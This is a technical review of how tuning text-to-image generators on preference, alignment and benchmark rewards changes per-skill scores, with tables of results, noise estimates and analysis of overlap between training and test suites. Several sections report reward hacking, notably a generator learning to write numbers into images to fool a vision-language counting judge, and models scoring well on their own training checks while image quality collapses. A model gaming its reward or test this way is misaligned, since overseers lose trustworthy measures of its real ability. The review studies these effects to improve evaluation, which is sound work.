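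Suppose τ is 0.03, the average change is +0.03, and two slices each show a drop of 0.10. For a slice with 83 prompts, w is 0.54 and the pooled estimate is −0.04. For a slice with 19 prompts, w is 0.21 and the pooled estimate is almost zero. The drop is therefore fair evidence that the skill with 83 prompts got worse, but very little evidence that the skill with 19 prompts did.

The method assumes that skills respond to tuning in broadly similar ways. This may not hold when the reward doesn't measure one skill at all, because the true change for that skill could be far from all the others. Pooling would then shrink the estimate of a real decline until it looked harmless. With only 12 skills, τ is also hard to estimate. A developer should therefore report both the pooled and raw figures, and collect more prompts for skills where they disagree.

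### Showing that tuning did no harm

Developers often want to say that tuning improved one skill without damaging the rest. Finding no significant losses doesn't establish this, since a skill tested with few prompts will rarely show a significant loss.

A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say 0.05, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance. If a slice with 83 prompts shows no change, its one-sided 95% lower limit is about −0.045, so it just passes. With 19 prompts, the lower limit is about −0.10, so the developer couldn't claim that negation was unharmed, even if its average score was identical before and after tuning.

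The same paper describes testing the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. A developer could generate two sets of images from the base model with different seeds, mix them, have them rated, and analyse them as if one set came from a tuned version. Any change in a slice's score would then be noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics package for language-model tests, notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. If the counting score moves by 0.06 between two sets of images from the base model, a rise of 0.06 after tuning could also be noise.

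## Generators tuned on preference and alignment rewards, examined by category

No study in this section had people rate a reward-tuned generator and its base model on TIFA, DSG-1k or Gecko and then compared the scores by skill. That would be the most direct way to learn how the tuning affects each skill. In the closest study, people compared the tuned and base versions by category, but on the researchers' own prompts. Later studies cover more skills on newer suites, but rely mostly on automatic judges.

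The rewards in these studies are either preference rewards or alignment rewards, which score only how well an image matches its prompt.

### People compare a tuned Stable Diffusion with its base

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow instructions about the number of objects, their colour and the background. They combined these instructions with common objects to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and people rated about 27,500 of the generator's images as good or bad. They rated 70% good for colour prompts and 67% for background prompts, but only 34% for counting prompts.

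The researchers trained a small network to predict these labels and used its predictions as the reward. They then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They mixed in ordinary training images to limit the damage to image quality.

For the test, nine raters compared four images from each version for each of 120 prompts. They judged match to the prompt and image quality separately, and could declare a tie. Half the prompts used objects from the labelled images. For those prompts, the votes split as follows:

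| Category | Match: tuned better | Match: base better | Quality: tuned better | Quality: base better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 58.9% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 28.3% |
| counting | 69.4% | 11.7% | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| background | 53.3% | 14.4% | 43.9% | 39.4% |

The tuned version matched the prompt better in all three categories. On colour prompts with new objects, such as tigers and wolves, it won 57.2% of the votes. This was almost the same share as for the labelled objects, so it had not simply memorised them.

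The order of the gains is less certain. Each row covers about 20 prompts, so the margin of error on a winning share could be as large as 21 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned version still got some counts wrong. A few of the counting prompts with new objects also specified a colour, as in "Four brown bears", so raters could have cast some of the counting votes for better colouring.

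Another comparison set the tuned model against the four highest-reward images out of 16 that the base model generated for each prompt. On counting prompts with familiar objects, the tuned model won 32.8% of the votes and lost 35.0%, so tuning did about as well as generating more images and choosing among them. With new objects, the tuned model won by 53.3% to 27.2%, but raters preferred the look of the base model's selected images in 52.2% of votes.

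The tuned version's images looked slightly better on familiar objects, but the paper reports a mild decline in image quality over all 120 prompts. On COCO captions, FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs, worsened from 13.97 to 16.76. It worsened to 26.59 when the researchers trained only on the labelled images. The raters saw only prompts about colour, number and background, so the study can't show whether tuning damaged other skills.

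### Rewards that are more accurate on some skills than others

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, tuned the same generator on ImageReward, the early preference reward described in the first section. Their training objective added a penalty for moving too far from the base model:

objective = α × reward − β × distance from the base model

Without the penalty, the tuned model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

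The main experiment used one training prompt for each of four categories: "A green colored rabbit" for colour, "A cat and a dog" for composition, "Four wolves in the park" for counting and "A dog on the moon" for location. The tuned models got higher ImageReward scores on their own training prompts, but this is weak evidence of better skills because ImageReward was also the reward used to tune them. Eight people also rated the images, but they compared two tuning methods with each other, so their votes don't show how either differed from the base model.

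A more useful result for interpreting slices is how often ImageReward chose the same image as people did, where guessing would score 50%:

| Kind of prompt | ImageReward's accuracy |
|---|---|
| colour | 86.1% |
| location | 79.7% |
| composition | 79.7% |
| counting | 73.7% |
| complex prompts from users | 65.1% |

ImageReward picked the wrong image in about one in seven comparisons for colour and one in four for counting. All else being equal, tuning on it should therefore improve colour more reliably than counting. A developer can measure these error rates before training and use them to decide which categories to watch, which is better justified than searching for surprises afterwards.

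Fan and colleagues also tuned the generator on the prompt "Four roses". The base model tended to draw whiskey-related images because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After tuning, it drew flowers, and the reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A suite could reasonably tag this prompt as counting and record a large gain, although tuning mainly changed which meaning of "roses" the generator drew. That would violate premise 4, which requires the change to come from the named skill.

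### What a generator loses when the reward covers only part of the goal

Other generators also show the trade-off Hong and colleagues found in Janus-Pro between looks and getting the right objects in the right arrangement. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP score alone, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. When they tuned it on the preference reward HPS alone, the HPS score improved for 88% of PartiPrompts images, but the CLIP score for only 37%.

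These are all automatic scores. The same team also had ten people compare a version tuned on several rewards with the base model, and the tuned version won 76% of the comparisons. Each judgement combined prompt fidelity and visual appeal, and the paper doesn't break the results down by skill.

The harm a preference reward does may depend on how good the generator already is. Hong and colleagues tuned a small and a large version of Janus-Pro and tested both on WISE, which uses GPT-4o to score consistency with the prompt, and LLM4LLM, which uses fine-tuned judges to score how well the image matches the text.

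| Generator and measure | Base | Tuned on HPS | Tuned on an object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, WISE consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.291 |
| small, LLM4LLM correspondence | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.537 |
| large, WISE consistency | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.445 |
| large, LLM4LLM correspondence | 0.542 | 0.521 | 0.557 |

HPS raised or maintained the small model's scores and lowered the large model's, while the detector reward raised all four scores. One possible explanation is that a weak generator benefits from any reward that favours recognisable pictures, while a stronger one starts out more faithful and so can lose more. Two sizes of one generator are too few to establish this, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that results on a small model will hold for a larger one.

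### Artefacts that most rewards fail to penalise

Hong and colleagues found structural artefacts in every setting, with both kinds of reward. These included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, they collected 202 image pairs, each with a clean image and one with artefacts for the same prompt, and checked which image each reward scored higher. Ties count as half correct in the last column.

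| Reward or quality score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| object detector (GDino) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| fine-tuned alignment judge (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
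| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Most of these accuracies are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but for different reasons. HPS scored one image higher in every pair and was right about half the time. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the faulty image the higher score more often than chance would explain. The detector usually gave both images the same score, but when the scores differed, it was right 46 times out of 59. During tuning, a tie doesn't train the generator to avoid the artefact.

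The researchers then built ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt optimised to detect such faults. It scored 0.80, but they developed it on a similar small set of images, so the score may be too high. Adding it to HPS when tuning the small Janus-Pro raised WISE realism from 0.45 to 0.58, but consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.296 to 0.300.

Faithfulness questions could therefore miss much of this damage. "Is there a bear?" and "Is there a person?" might both get a "yes" for the merged figure. Artefacts can also distort scores on counting prompts, because two fused dogs could count as one or two. A developer should have raters mark artefacts separately, as the annotators in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* did for plausibility.

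### Four rewards and ten dimensions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, give the most detailed breakdown of one generator tuned on different rewards. They tuned FLUX.1-dev four times and tested each version on UniGenBench, their own suite of 600 prompts.

UniGenBench has ten dimensions, which correspond roughly to skills, and 27 sub-dimensions. Each prompt has one to five testpoints, each stating one thing the image should show. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and testpoints, and it also checks whether an image meets each testpoint. The score for a sub-dimension is the share of its testpoints that the images meet, and the score for a dimension is the average of its sub-dimension scores.

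The next table gives the base model's scores and the change after tuning on each reward. HPSv2 and UnifiedReward score one image at a time. The last column gives results for the researchers' own method, in which a vision-language model compares pairs of images.

| Dimension | Base | HPSv2 | HPSv2 + CLIP | UnifiedReward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| style | 83.9 | −8.7 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +4.5 |
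| world knowledge | 88.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| attribute | 67.8 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.7 | +7.2 |
| action | 62.2 | −3.2 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +7.6 |
| relationship | 67.3 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +9.3 |
| logical reasoning | 30.9 | −2.7 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +13.2 |
| grammar | 61.0 | −2.9 | −1.6 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| compound | 47.0 | −1.2 | +3.6 | +5.3 | +15.4 |
| layout | 71.8 | −3.9 | −0.8 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
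| written text | 32.2 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +15.0 |
| **overall** | **61.3** | **−2.5** | **+0.5** | **+2.3** | **+8.2** |

The paper's headline gains of 5.84 points overall, 12.69 for text and 12.04 for logical reasoning are for the pairwise version over the UnifiedReward version. Over the base model, the pairwise version gains 8.16 points overall, 14.95 for text and 13.18 for logical reasoning. Its largest gain over the base model is on compound prompts, which combine several ideas or features in one image.

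Tuning on HPSv2 lowered all ten scores but raised all four of the paper's quality measures, including ImageReward (from 1.27 to 1.34) and an aesthetic score (from 6.13 to 6.20). A developer who checked only those four measures would have seen no problem. The tuned model's images tended to be over-saturated, and their quality collapsed with longer training.

Some of HPSv2's losses may still be noise. The paper also scores the untuned FLUX.1-dev in a separate comparison of many generators, and the model's two sets of scores differ by up to 1.4 points. This is in effect the test described earlier, in which a developer compares a model with itself. Five of HPSv2's ten losses are smaller than 1.4 points. The losses in style, layout, action, grammar and logical reasoning are larger, and the loss in style is by far the largest.

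The repeated scores also weaken the result for grammar, which covers pronouns, consistency and negation. The pairwise version gained 2.3 points over one of the base model's scores but only 1.0 over the other. Both sets of base scores came from the same suite, so new prompts would add further uncertainty.

The researchers generated 5,000 training prompts with the same Gemini-based method they used for the test prompts. The two sets don't overlap, but the image generator was trained on the same kinds of request, so UniGenBench is not a fully held-out suite.

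### Which part of the pairwise method helped

Wang and colleagues trained all four versions with GRPO, which draws a group of images for one prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (image's reward − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. The researchers call this an illusory advantage, because tiny and perhaps meaningless differences in reward can affect training as strongly as large ones.

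The proposed solution replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats. But it still divides by the standard deviation, so a clear ranking of four images still gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any benefit must come from a better ranking or better spacing between the images, not from smaller advantages.

One of the paper's experiments helps separate these explanations by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates without changing the reward model. This reduced the drift towards unnaturally dark images but raised the UnigenBench score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to the model that compares images directly raised the score to 69.5. Most of the gain in faithfulness therefore came from the better pairwise model.

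### When two suites give opposite results for one skill

The attribute dimension in UniGenBench combines counting with colour, size, shape, material and facial expression. Wang and colleagues give sub-dimension scores for the base model but not for the tuned ones, so counting could have got worse even though the attribute score rose by 7.2 points.

They also tested the models on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, another automatically scored benchmark, and these do report counting separately:

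| Skill and benchmark | Base | HPSv2 | UnifiedReward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting, GenEval | 71.6 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| counting, T2I-CompBench | 61.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| colour, GenEval | 77.7 | 73.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| colour, T2I-CompBench | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| position, GenEval | 18.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 26.0 |
| 2D position, T2I-CompBench | 28.0 | 22.1 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

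After tuning on HPSv2, counting scores fell on both GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which is stronger evidence of a real loss than a drop on one benchmark would be. Position scores rose by 2.5 points on GenEval but fell by 6.0 points on T2I-CompBench. This disagreement could come from noise, different prompts or judging errors on the tuned model's images, so neither result establishes a change in the generator's general ability to position objects.

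Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, provide an even clearer example. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards and tested it on TIIF and UniGenBench++, each with short and long prompts. Tuning on HPSv3, a newer preference reward, changed the scores as follows:

| Category | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
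| style | +6.7 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −9.0 |
| written text | +16.3 | +20.4 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| attributes | +5.5 | +3.0 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| relations | −1.1 | −2.6 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| **overall** | **+3.5** | **+1.6** | **−2.2** | **−1.4** |

HPSv3 appears to help on TIIF and hurt on UniGenBench++. For style, TIIF's small sample probably explains part of the conflict. Nearly all TIIF style scores are multiples of 3.3 points, as they would be with 30 images, so a change of 6.7 points is a difference of only two images.

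The difference in written text is harder to dismiss. UniGenBench marks each testpoint pass or fail, as DSG does with its questions, so a sign with nearly correct text may still score zero. If TIIF gives credit for partly correct text, both results could be accurate for the same generator. A developer needs to know which kind of improvement each suite's text score measures before comparing them.

Tuning on PickScore, another of the rewards, left the overall score on short UniGenBench++ prompts at 61.0. Scores fell by 2.8 points for style and 2.1 for compound prompts, and rose by 2.7 for layout and 2.2 for relations, but most of these changes are small enough to be noise.

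### Rubrics instead of one preference score

Kao and colleagues suggest that preference rewards cause some of these losses by reducing everything to a single number. In one example, the prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The model tuned on HPSv3 added a person, and its image still received a high HPSv3 score.

Their alternative learns a set of written rules, called rubrics, from 256 pairs of images for which human preferences were available. It works in four steps:

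1. A vision-language model looks at each pair and proposes rules that would explain why people preferred one image.
2. Another vision-language model scores both images on every rule, using its probability of answering "yes".
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices and drops rules that add little.
4. The method looks at pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly, proposes new rules and repeats the process.

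The final reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score on rule 1 + w₂ × score on rule 2 + … + w_N × score on rule N

The same rules apply to every prompt, unlike TIFA or DSG questions, which are specific to one prompt.

Tuning with rules learned from HPSv3's preference data raised the overall score on short UniGenBench++ prompts by 1.7 points instead of lowering it by 2.2. Style rose by 2.4, relations by 5.0 and layout by 3.8, but grammar still fell by 3.7. All six tuned versions scored lower than the base model on grammar for short prompts, by 1.1 to 9.1 points, but five of the six scored higher on grammar for long prompts.

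Grammar was also one of the dimensions that improved least in FLUX.1-dev. Preference data may contain few pairs where the choice depends on noticing a word such as "no", which would give the reward little training signal for negation. Neither paper tests this explanation, but a developer who tunes on preferences has good reason to plan in advance to check negation prompts separately.

Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the base model, and the others came from versions tuned with a preference score, an earlier rubric method and the new method. The new method won 44.8% of the choices, against 25% expected by chance. The reported 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about as wide as 600 independent votes would give, but the votes covered only 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study doesn't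 divide the votes by category, so they can't confirm the skill-level changes.

### Style losses and the judge's errors

Across these studies, scores fell most consistently in style. HPSv2 lowered style scores in FLUX.1-dev, and HPSv3 and PickScore lowered them in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both short and long UniGenBench++ prompts. This is probably because a preference reward scores certain looks higher, while the prompts specify many different ones. UnifiedReward and the pairwise reward both raised style scores, so the loss isn't inevitable.

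The two suites behind this pattern are closely related, so an error in how they measure style could affect both studies. Wang and colleagues did check Gemini's verdicts on UniGenBench against the majority judgment of five annotators on 400 testpoints, 40 for each dimension. The verdicts matched on 83% of the testpoints, ranging from 79% for compound prompts and logical reasoning to 90% for style.

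If roughly half the testpoints were met, the agreement figures imply that the judge's acceptance rate is about 0.66 higher for correct images than for wrong ones (s − f in the earlier notation). Measured changes would then be about two thirds of the true ones, so the pairwise reward's real gains could be larger than the table shows.

The check mixed images from generators of varying strength and didn't compare a tuned model with its base, so it can't show whether Gemini makes the same errors on tuned and untuned images. With 40 testpoints per dimension, it is also too small to detect a modest difference in error rates.

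### How well each study supports a claim about a skill

The four premises from the first section show where each study is strong and where it needs more evidence:

| Study | Slice tests its skill | Ratings measure success | Change exceeds noise | Change comes from that skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | mostly, though some counting prompts add a colour | yes, people judged match separately | yes for a gain, no for the order of gains | not tested |
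| Fan and colleagues | only one training prompt per category | no, the reward judged its own gains | unclear | not tested, and "Four roses" shows the risk |
| Hong and colleagues | the scores are broader than single skills | uncertain, automatic judges only | unclear | doubtful, since scenes also became simpler |
| Wang and colleagues | yes for single testpoints, less so for broad dimensions | fairly well, but not checked on tuned images separately | yes for the largest changes | some support for colour |
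| Kao and colleagues | varies between suites | uncertain, because suites conflict | only for some larger changes | not tested |

The support for colour in the fourth row comes from a calculation that the paper doesn't make. GenEval has one category for drawing two objects and another for drawing two objects in different colours. Dividing the colour score by the object score gives a rough estimate of how often the colours are right when both objects are there:

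| FLUX.1-dev version | Both objects present | Objects and colours right | Colours right when objects are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 80% | 42% | 53% |
| HPSv2 | 75% | 35% | 46% |
| UnifiedReward | 83% | 50% | 60% |
| pairwise reward | 86% | 57% | 66% |

The pairwise version's figure in the last column rose from about 53% to 66%, which suggests that the generator also became better at putting each colour on the right object. Including objects more often would not have raised this figure by itself. For HPSv2, both the object score and the estimated colour accuracy fell.

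The estimate is rough because the two categories use different prompts, and some pairs of objects are harder to draw than others. GenEval's detector could also misclassify the colours in HPSv2's over-saturated images, which would make the loss look larger than it is. Having people answer the object and colour questions for the same images would avoid both problems.

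## Generators tuned on the questions that test them

A question-based score is an attractive reward for training image generators because it already measures faithfulness. Hu and colleagues suggested this use in the paper that introduced TIFA. Their recommended VQA model took about 1.6 seconds to score an image, much less than a diffusion model takes to generate one, so they considered reinforcement learning with the TIFA score feasible. Other teams have since tuned generators on TIFA-style questions, on prompts resembling those in a test suite, or on a benchmark's automatic checks.

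A suite is no longer held out once its prompts, questions or answerer have been used to tune the generator. A slice score can then rise because the generator has adapted to the test, even if it has gained little of the skill being tested.

### Four kinds of overlap

Training and testing can share four things, each with a different effect on a slice score:

| Shared element | What can raise the slice score | Do human raters remove the problem? |
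|---|---|---|
| prompts | practice on the exact requests in the test | no |
| prompt patterns, such as "a photo of four dogs" | practice on requests in the same form | no |
| question generator | attention to whatever it usually asks about | only if they judge the image without its questions |
| answerer | images that it wrongly accepts | yes |

When a generator's tuning data shares prompts or patterns with the test, its images may be correct, and a careful rater would pass them. But the generator may not do as well on other requests for the same skill. Checking that requires new prompts, because adding raters only repeats the judgment on the same images.

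Using the same question generator for training and testing can leave the same gaps in both. For example, the DSG questions about "A wood carving of an owl" never established whether the carving depicted an owl. An image generator tuned on such questions could fail to meet that requirement, and people answering the same questions wouldn't notice, though people who marked words in the prompt or compared whole images might.

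The fourth kind violates premise 2, that the ratings measure success at the skill. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report a clear case in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the tuning method DDPO. They tuned a generator on prompts for a given number of animals, using a vision-language model to supply the reward. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, and the vision-language model rewarded it. A person counting the animals would have marked the image wrong.

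### DreamSync: the same kind of questions, with people as a check

*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used VQA answers to choose training images. A language model, PaLM 2, wrote 28,250 prompts and about 239,000 questions in the style of TIFA. The generator drew eight images per prompt, and the VQA model BLIP-2 answered the questions about them. For SDXL, the researchers kept images that scored at least 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 on an automatic aesthetic measure, then trained the generator on the best-looking one for each prompt. They repeated the process three times. The two filters served as a reward without reinforcement learning.

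The researchers tested SDXL before and after tuning with several answerers:

| Suite | Answerer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2, which also chose the training images | 83.5 | 85.2 | +1.7 |
| TIFA | PaLI | 90.1 | 92.0 | +1.9 |
| DSG-1k | PaLI | 83.4 | 86.3 | +2.9 |
| DSG-1k | people | 70.9 | 74.3 | +3.4 |

The TIFA gain did not shrink when PaLI answered the questions instead of BLIP-2, which suggests that tuning did not mainly exploit BLIP-2's errors. On DSG-1k, three people answered each of 8,183 questions, and the tuned version scored higher in every category. The studies of preference and alignment rewards had no such direct human comparison on any of the three suites.

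The training prompts covered TIFA's 12 categories, so the researchers treat TIFA's prompts as familiar and use DSG-1k to test unfamiliar ones. But PaLM 2 also wrote the published DSG questions, although with different instructions. Having people answer those questions doesn't remove this third kind of overlap.

The instructions for human scoring also told raters to choose Unsure if a question assumed something false, such as the presence of a missing object, and Unsure earned half a mark. The earlier picture of two battered doors without a motorcycle would therefore score 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58, instead of the 0.33 it would get under the standard DSG rule. Adding a motorcycle of the wrong colour would lower the colour score from half a mark to zero. These category scores therefore aren't comparable with those of Cho and colleagues.

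A smaller comparison found no difference. Three of the paper's authors compared pairs of images for 200 prompts and chose the one that matched the prompt better. With ties split equally, the tuned version received 50.08% of the votes. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, and for most prompts they said they couldn't tell.

Sun and colleagues take this as a reason to ask detailed questions instead, which seems right. A 3.4-point gain on about eight questions per image amounts to one extra correct answer for every four images, so most pairs should look equally faithful. But the near tie could also mean that the tuned generator improved mainly on the kinds of detail the questions cover. With 200 prompts and so many ties, the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

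### SELMA: training on the suite's own styles of prompt

In *SELMA*, Li, Cho and colleagues (2024) tuned a generator on prompts closer to those in the test. They took three example prompts from each of five sources represented in DSG-1k, including CountBench for counting and Localized Narratives for long descriptions, but excluded the test prompts themselves. GPT-3.5 then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per source, and the generator drew one image for each. They trained a separate small add-on to the generator, called an expert, on each set and averaged the five experts into one.

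The researchers did not use a reward to filter the images, so a picture with the wrong number of objects could still become a training example. However, they saved the model every 1,000 training steps and kept the version with the best DSG score, so the test's prompts, questions and question-answering model influenced which version they chose.

Choosing among versions can't explain most of the gain, however. Training lasted 5,000 steps, so there were about five versions to choose from. If they were all equally good and the noise on the overall score was about 0.8 points, the best of five would look better by about one point on average. The actual gain for SDXL was 6.9 points. These were the changes by skill, with mPLUG answering the DSG questions and BLIP-2 the TIFA questions:

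| Skill | Change on TIFA | Change on DSG-1k |
|---|---|---|
| colour | +2.5 | +6.6 |
| spatial | +1.9 | +8.0 |
| counting | +1.4 | +13.2 |
| material | −0.5 | +13.4 |
| shape | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| written text | – | +16.4 |
| **all questions** | **+2.7** | **+6.9** |

Every skill that both suites test improved more on DSG-1k, whose prompt styles the generator was tuned on. Shared patterns would produce this gap, but the suites also use different questions and answerers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from tuning. The drop in shape on TIFA amounts to one question out of 69.

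The most striking case is counting, where SDXL gained 13.2 points on DSG-1k. That is more than the margin of error, about 9 points for 190 questions, but the gain on TIFA could easily be noise. With the same method, Stable Diffusion 2's counting scores fell by 0.7 points on TIFA and 3.0 on DSG-1k. A developer who saw only SDXL's DSG-1k score would be far too confident that the method teaches counting.

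The gain in written text is doubtful for another reason. mPLUG passed the original SDXL on 60% of the text questions, far above the 2% to 5% that human raters gave the three generators Cho and colleagues tested. SDXL may well write better than those generators, but mPLUG may also accept almost any lettering, as PaLI does. If so, the tuned model could have gained 16 points by adding more letters to its images, even if they didn't spell the right words.

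Li and colleagues also had three people compare the images SDXL made for 200 DSG-1k prompts before and after tuning. The tuned version got 241 votes, the original got 114, and 245 were ties. The paper reports a 67.9% preference for the tuned version, which leaves out the ties.

The published counts also allow a rough test of shared patterns, by separating the five practised sources from the rest:

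| Prompts | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five practised sources | 107 | 33 | 136 | 76% |
| all other sources | 134 | 81 | 109 | 62% |

People preferred the tuned version on both groups, so the improvement wasn't limited to the sources used in tuning. It was larger on those sources, perhaps because some of the gain came from familiar patterns, but the difference could be chance if the three votes on each prompt usually agreed. The other sources aren't entirely new either, since they include a second set of long descriptions and a second set of prompts from real users.

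### Flow-GRPO: the benchmark's checker as the reward

The overlap is greater still in the Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Bhatnagar tested. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, generated training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and rewarded the images with its own detector-based checks. For counting, the reward was:

reward = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| ÷ objects requested

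An image with three dogs instead of four would score 0.75. The researchers removed the test prompts from the training data, including versions that differed only in the order of the objects. This addressed the first kind of overlap but left the other three, with GenEval's fixed rules used in place of generated questions.

They also tuned the generator on 60 types of object and tested it on 20 others. The table compares this with the main result:

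| GenEval category | Base | Tuned | Base, new objects | Tuned, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| colours on two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| **overall** | **0.63** | **0.95** | **0.64** | **0.90** |

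Most of the gain carried over to new objects, so the generator had not simply memorised the objects it practised. The gains on new objects were smaller, at 0.58 instead of 0.75 for position and 0.33 instead of 0.45 for counting. In a separate test, a generator tuned to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on requests for five or six, so what it learned extended to larger numbers, although it still failed about half the time.

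The size of each gain also reflects the training mix. The researchers used more prompts from categories where the base model was weak, so of every 17 training prompts, 7 were for position, 5 for counting and only 1 for colour. A large gain in position therefore doesn't show that position is easier to teach than colour.

T2I-CompBench++ uses different objects and relationships from GenEval, and the tuned model improved less on it. Its score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and counting rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Colour and shape improved slightly, while texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. These results support the claim that position and counting improved beyond GenEval's own prompts. However, the two benchmarks score images differently, so the smaller gains don't show how much of the GenEval result was adaptation to the test.

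None of these tests replaces the automatic judges with people. Bhatnagar's comparison did, and it found only about half the advantage that a GenEval-style detector measured.

A generator can score almost perfectly on the checks used to train it and still produce much worse images than before. Liu and colleagues tuned another version without the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. It scored 0.95 on GenEval, the same as the version with the penalty. But on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, its score on DrawBench prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77, while the version with the penalty scored 4.01.

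### Three suites with shared sources

A developer who tunes on one suite can get some confirmation from the other two, but less than if the suites shared no prompts. DSG-1k includes 160 TIFA prompts, about 15% of its total. If tuning raised scores on those prompts by ten points and changed nothing else, the DSG-1k average would rise by 1.5 points.

Because Gecko(R) and DSG-1k share their source datasets, an image generator tuned on captions like those in CountBench could score higher on both without getting better at other counting requests. If people rate Gecko(R) with DSG(H), the questions behind both results also come from the same question generator.

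A developer can easily find identical prompts by comparing the published files and remove them from one of the suites. Shared styles are harder to remove. Gecko(S) is a better check than Gecko(R) because a language model wrote most of its prompts to new specifications. If people rated Gecko(S) by marking words in its prompts, agreement with DSG-1k would be much stronger evidence than agreement between DSG-1k and Gecko(R) when both use the same question method.

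### Separation in 2026

Newer work takes more care over shared prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tuned the generator Qwen-Image with written corrections instead of a numerical reward. A vision-language model inspects each image and describes what is wrong, and a second model writes a more detailed prompt that includes the correction. Training then teaches the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the detailed one.

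For GenEval 2, the researchers built 50,000 training prompts and a development set of 800, and used the official 800 for testing. They excluded any new prompt that matched an official one in wording or described the same scene. The check ignored the order of objects and treated opposite relations as equivalent, so "a dog left of a cat" would match "a cat right of a dog". They compared training methods on 100 development prompts to keep the choice of method separate from the test. For one main result, they reported the version they had planned to use, although a later one scored higher.

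These steps deal with shared prompts and reduce the risk of choosing a model by its test score. The other three kinds of overlap remain to some degree:

- **Patterns.** The training prompts for the original GenEval follow its format.
- **Questions.** The instructions for the corrections focus on objects, exact counts, attributes and spatial relations, which are also most of what GenEval 2 tests.
- **Answerer.** Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct writes the detailed prompts and also answers GenEval 2's questions. A closely related model inspects the training images.

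Results from a different answerer are somewhat reassuring on the last point. After training with corrections from the Qwen models and a check that each correction worked, the 2512 version of Qwen-Image rose from 31.9 to 35.1 on Soft-TIFA GM, which estimates whether an image meets every requirement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played no part in training, answered the questions, the share of individual requirements met also rose, from 81.5% to 82.8%.

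The much larger gain for Qwen-Image-2.1 has no such check on the official prompts. Over three training runs, its average Soft-TIFA AM, which estimates the share of requirements met, rose from 58.6 to 79.5, with Qwen3-VL as the only model answering the questions. The paper's "HumanPref" score doesn't provide that check, because Gemini produces it.

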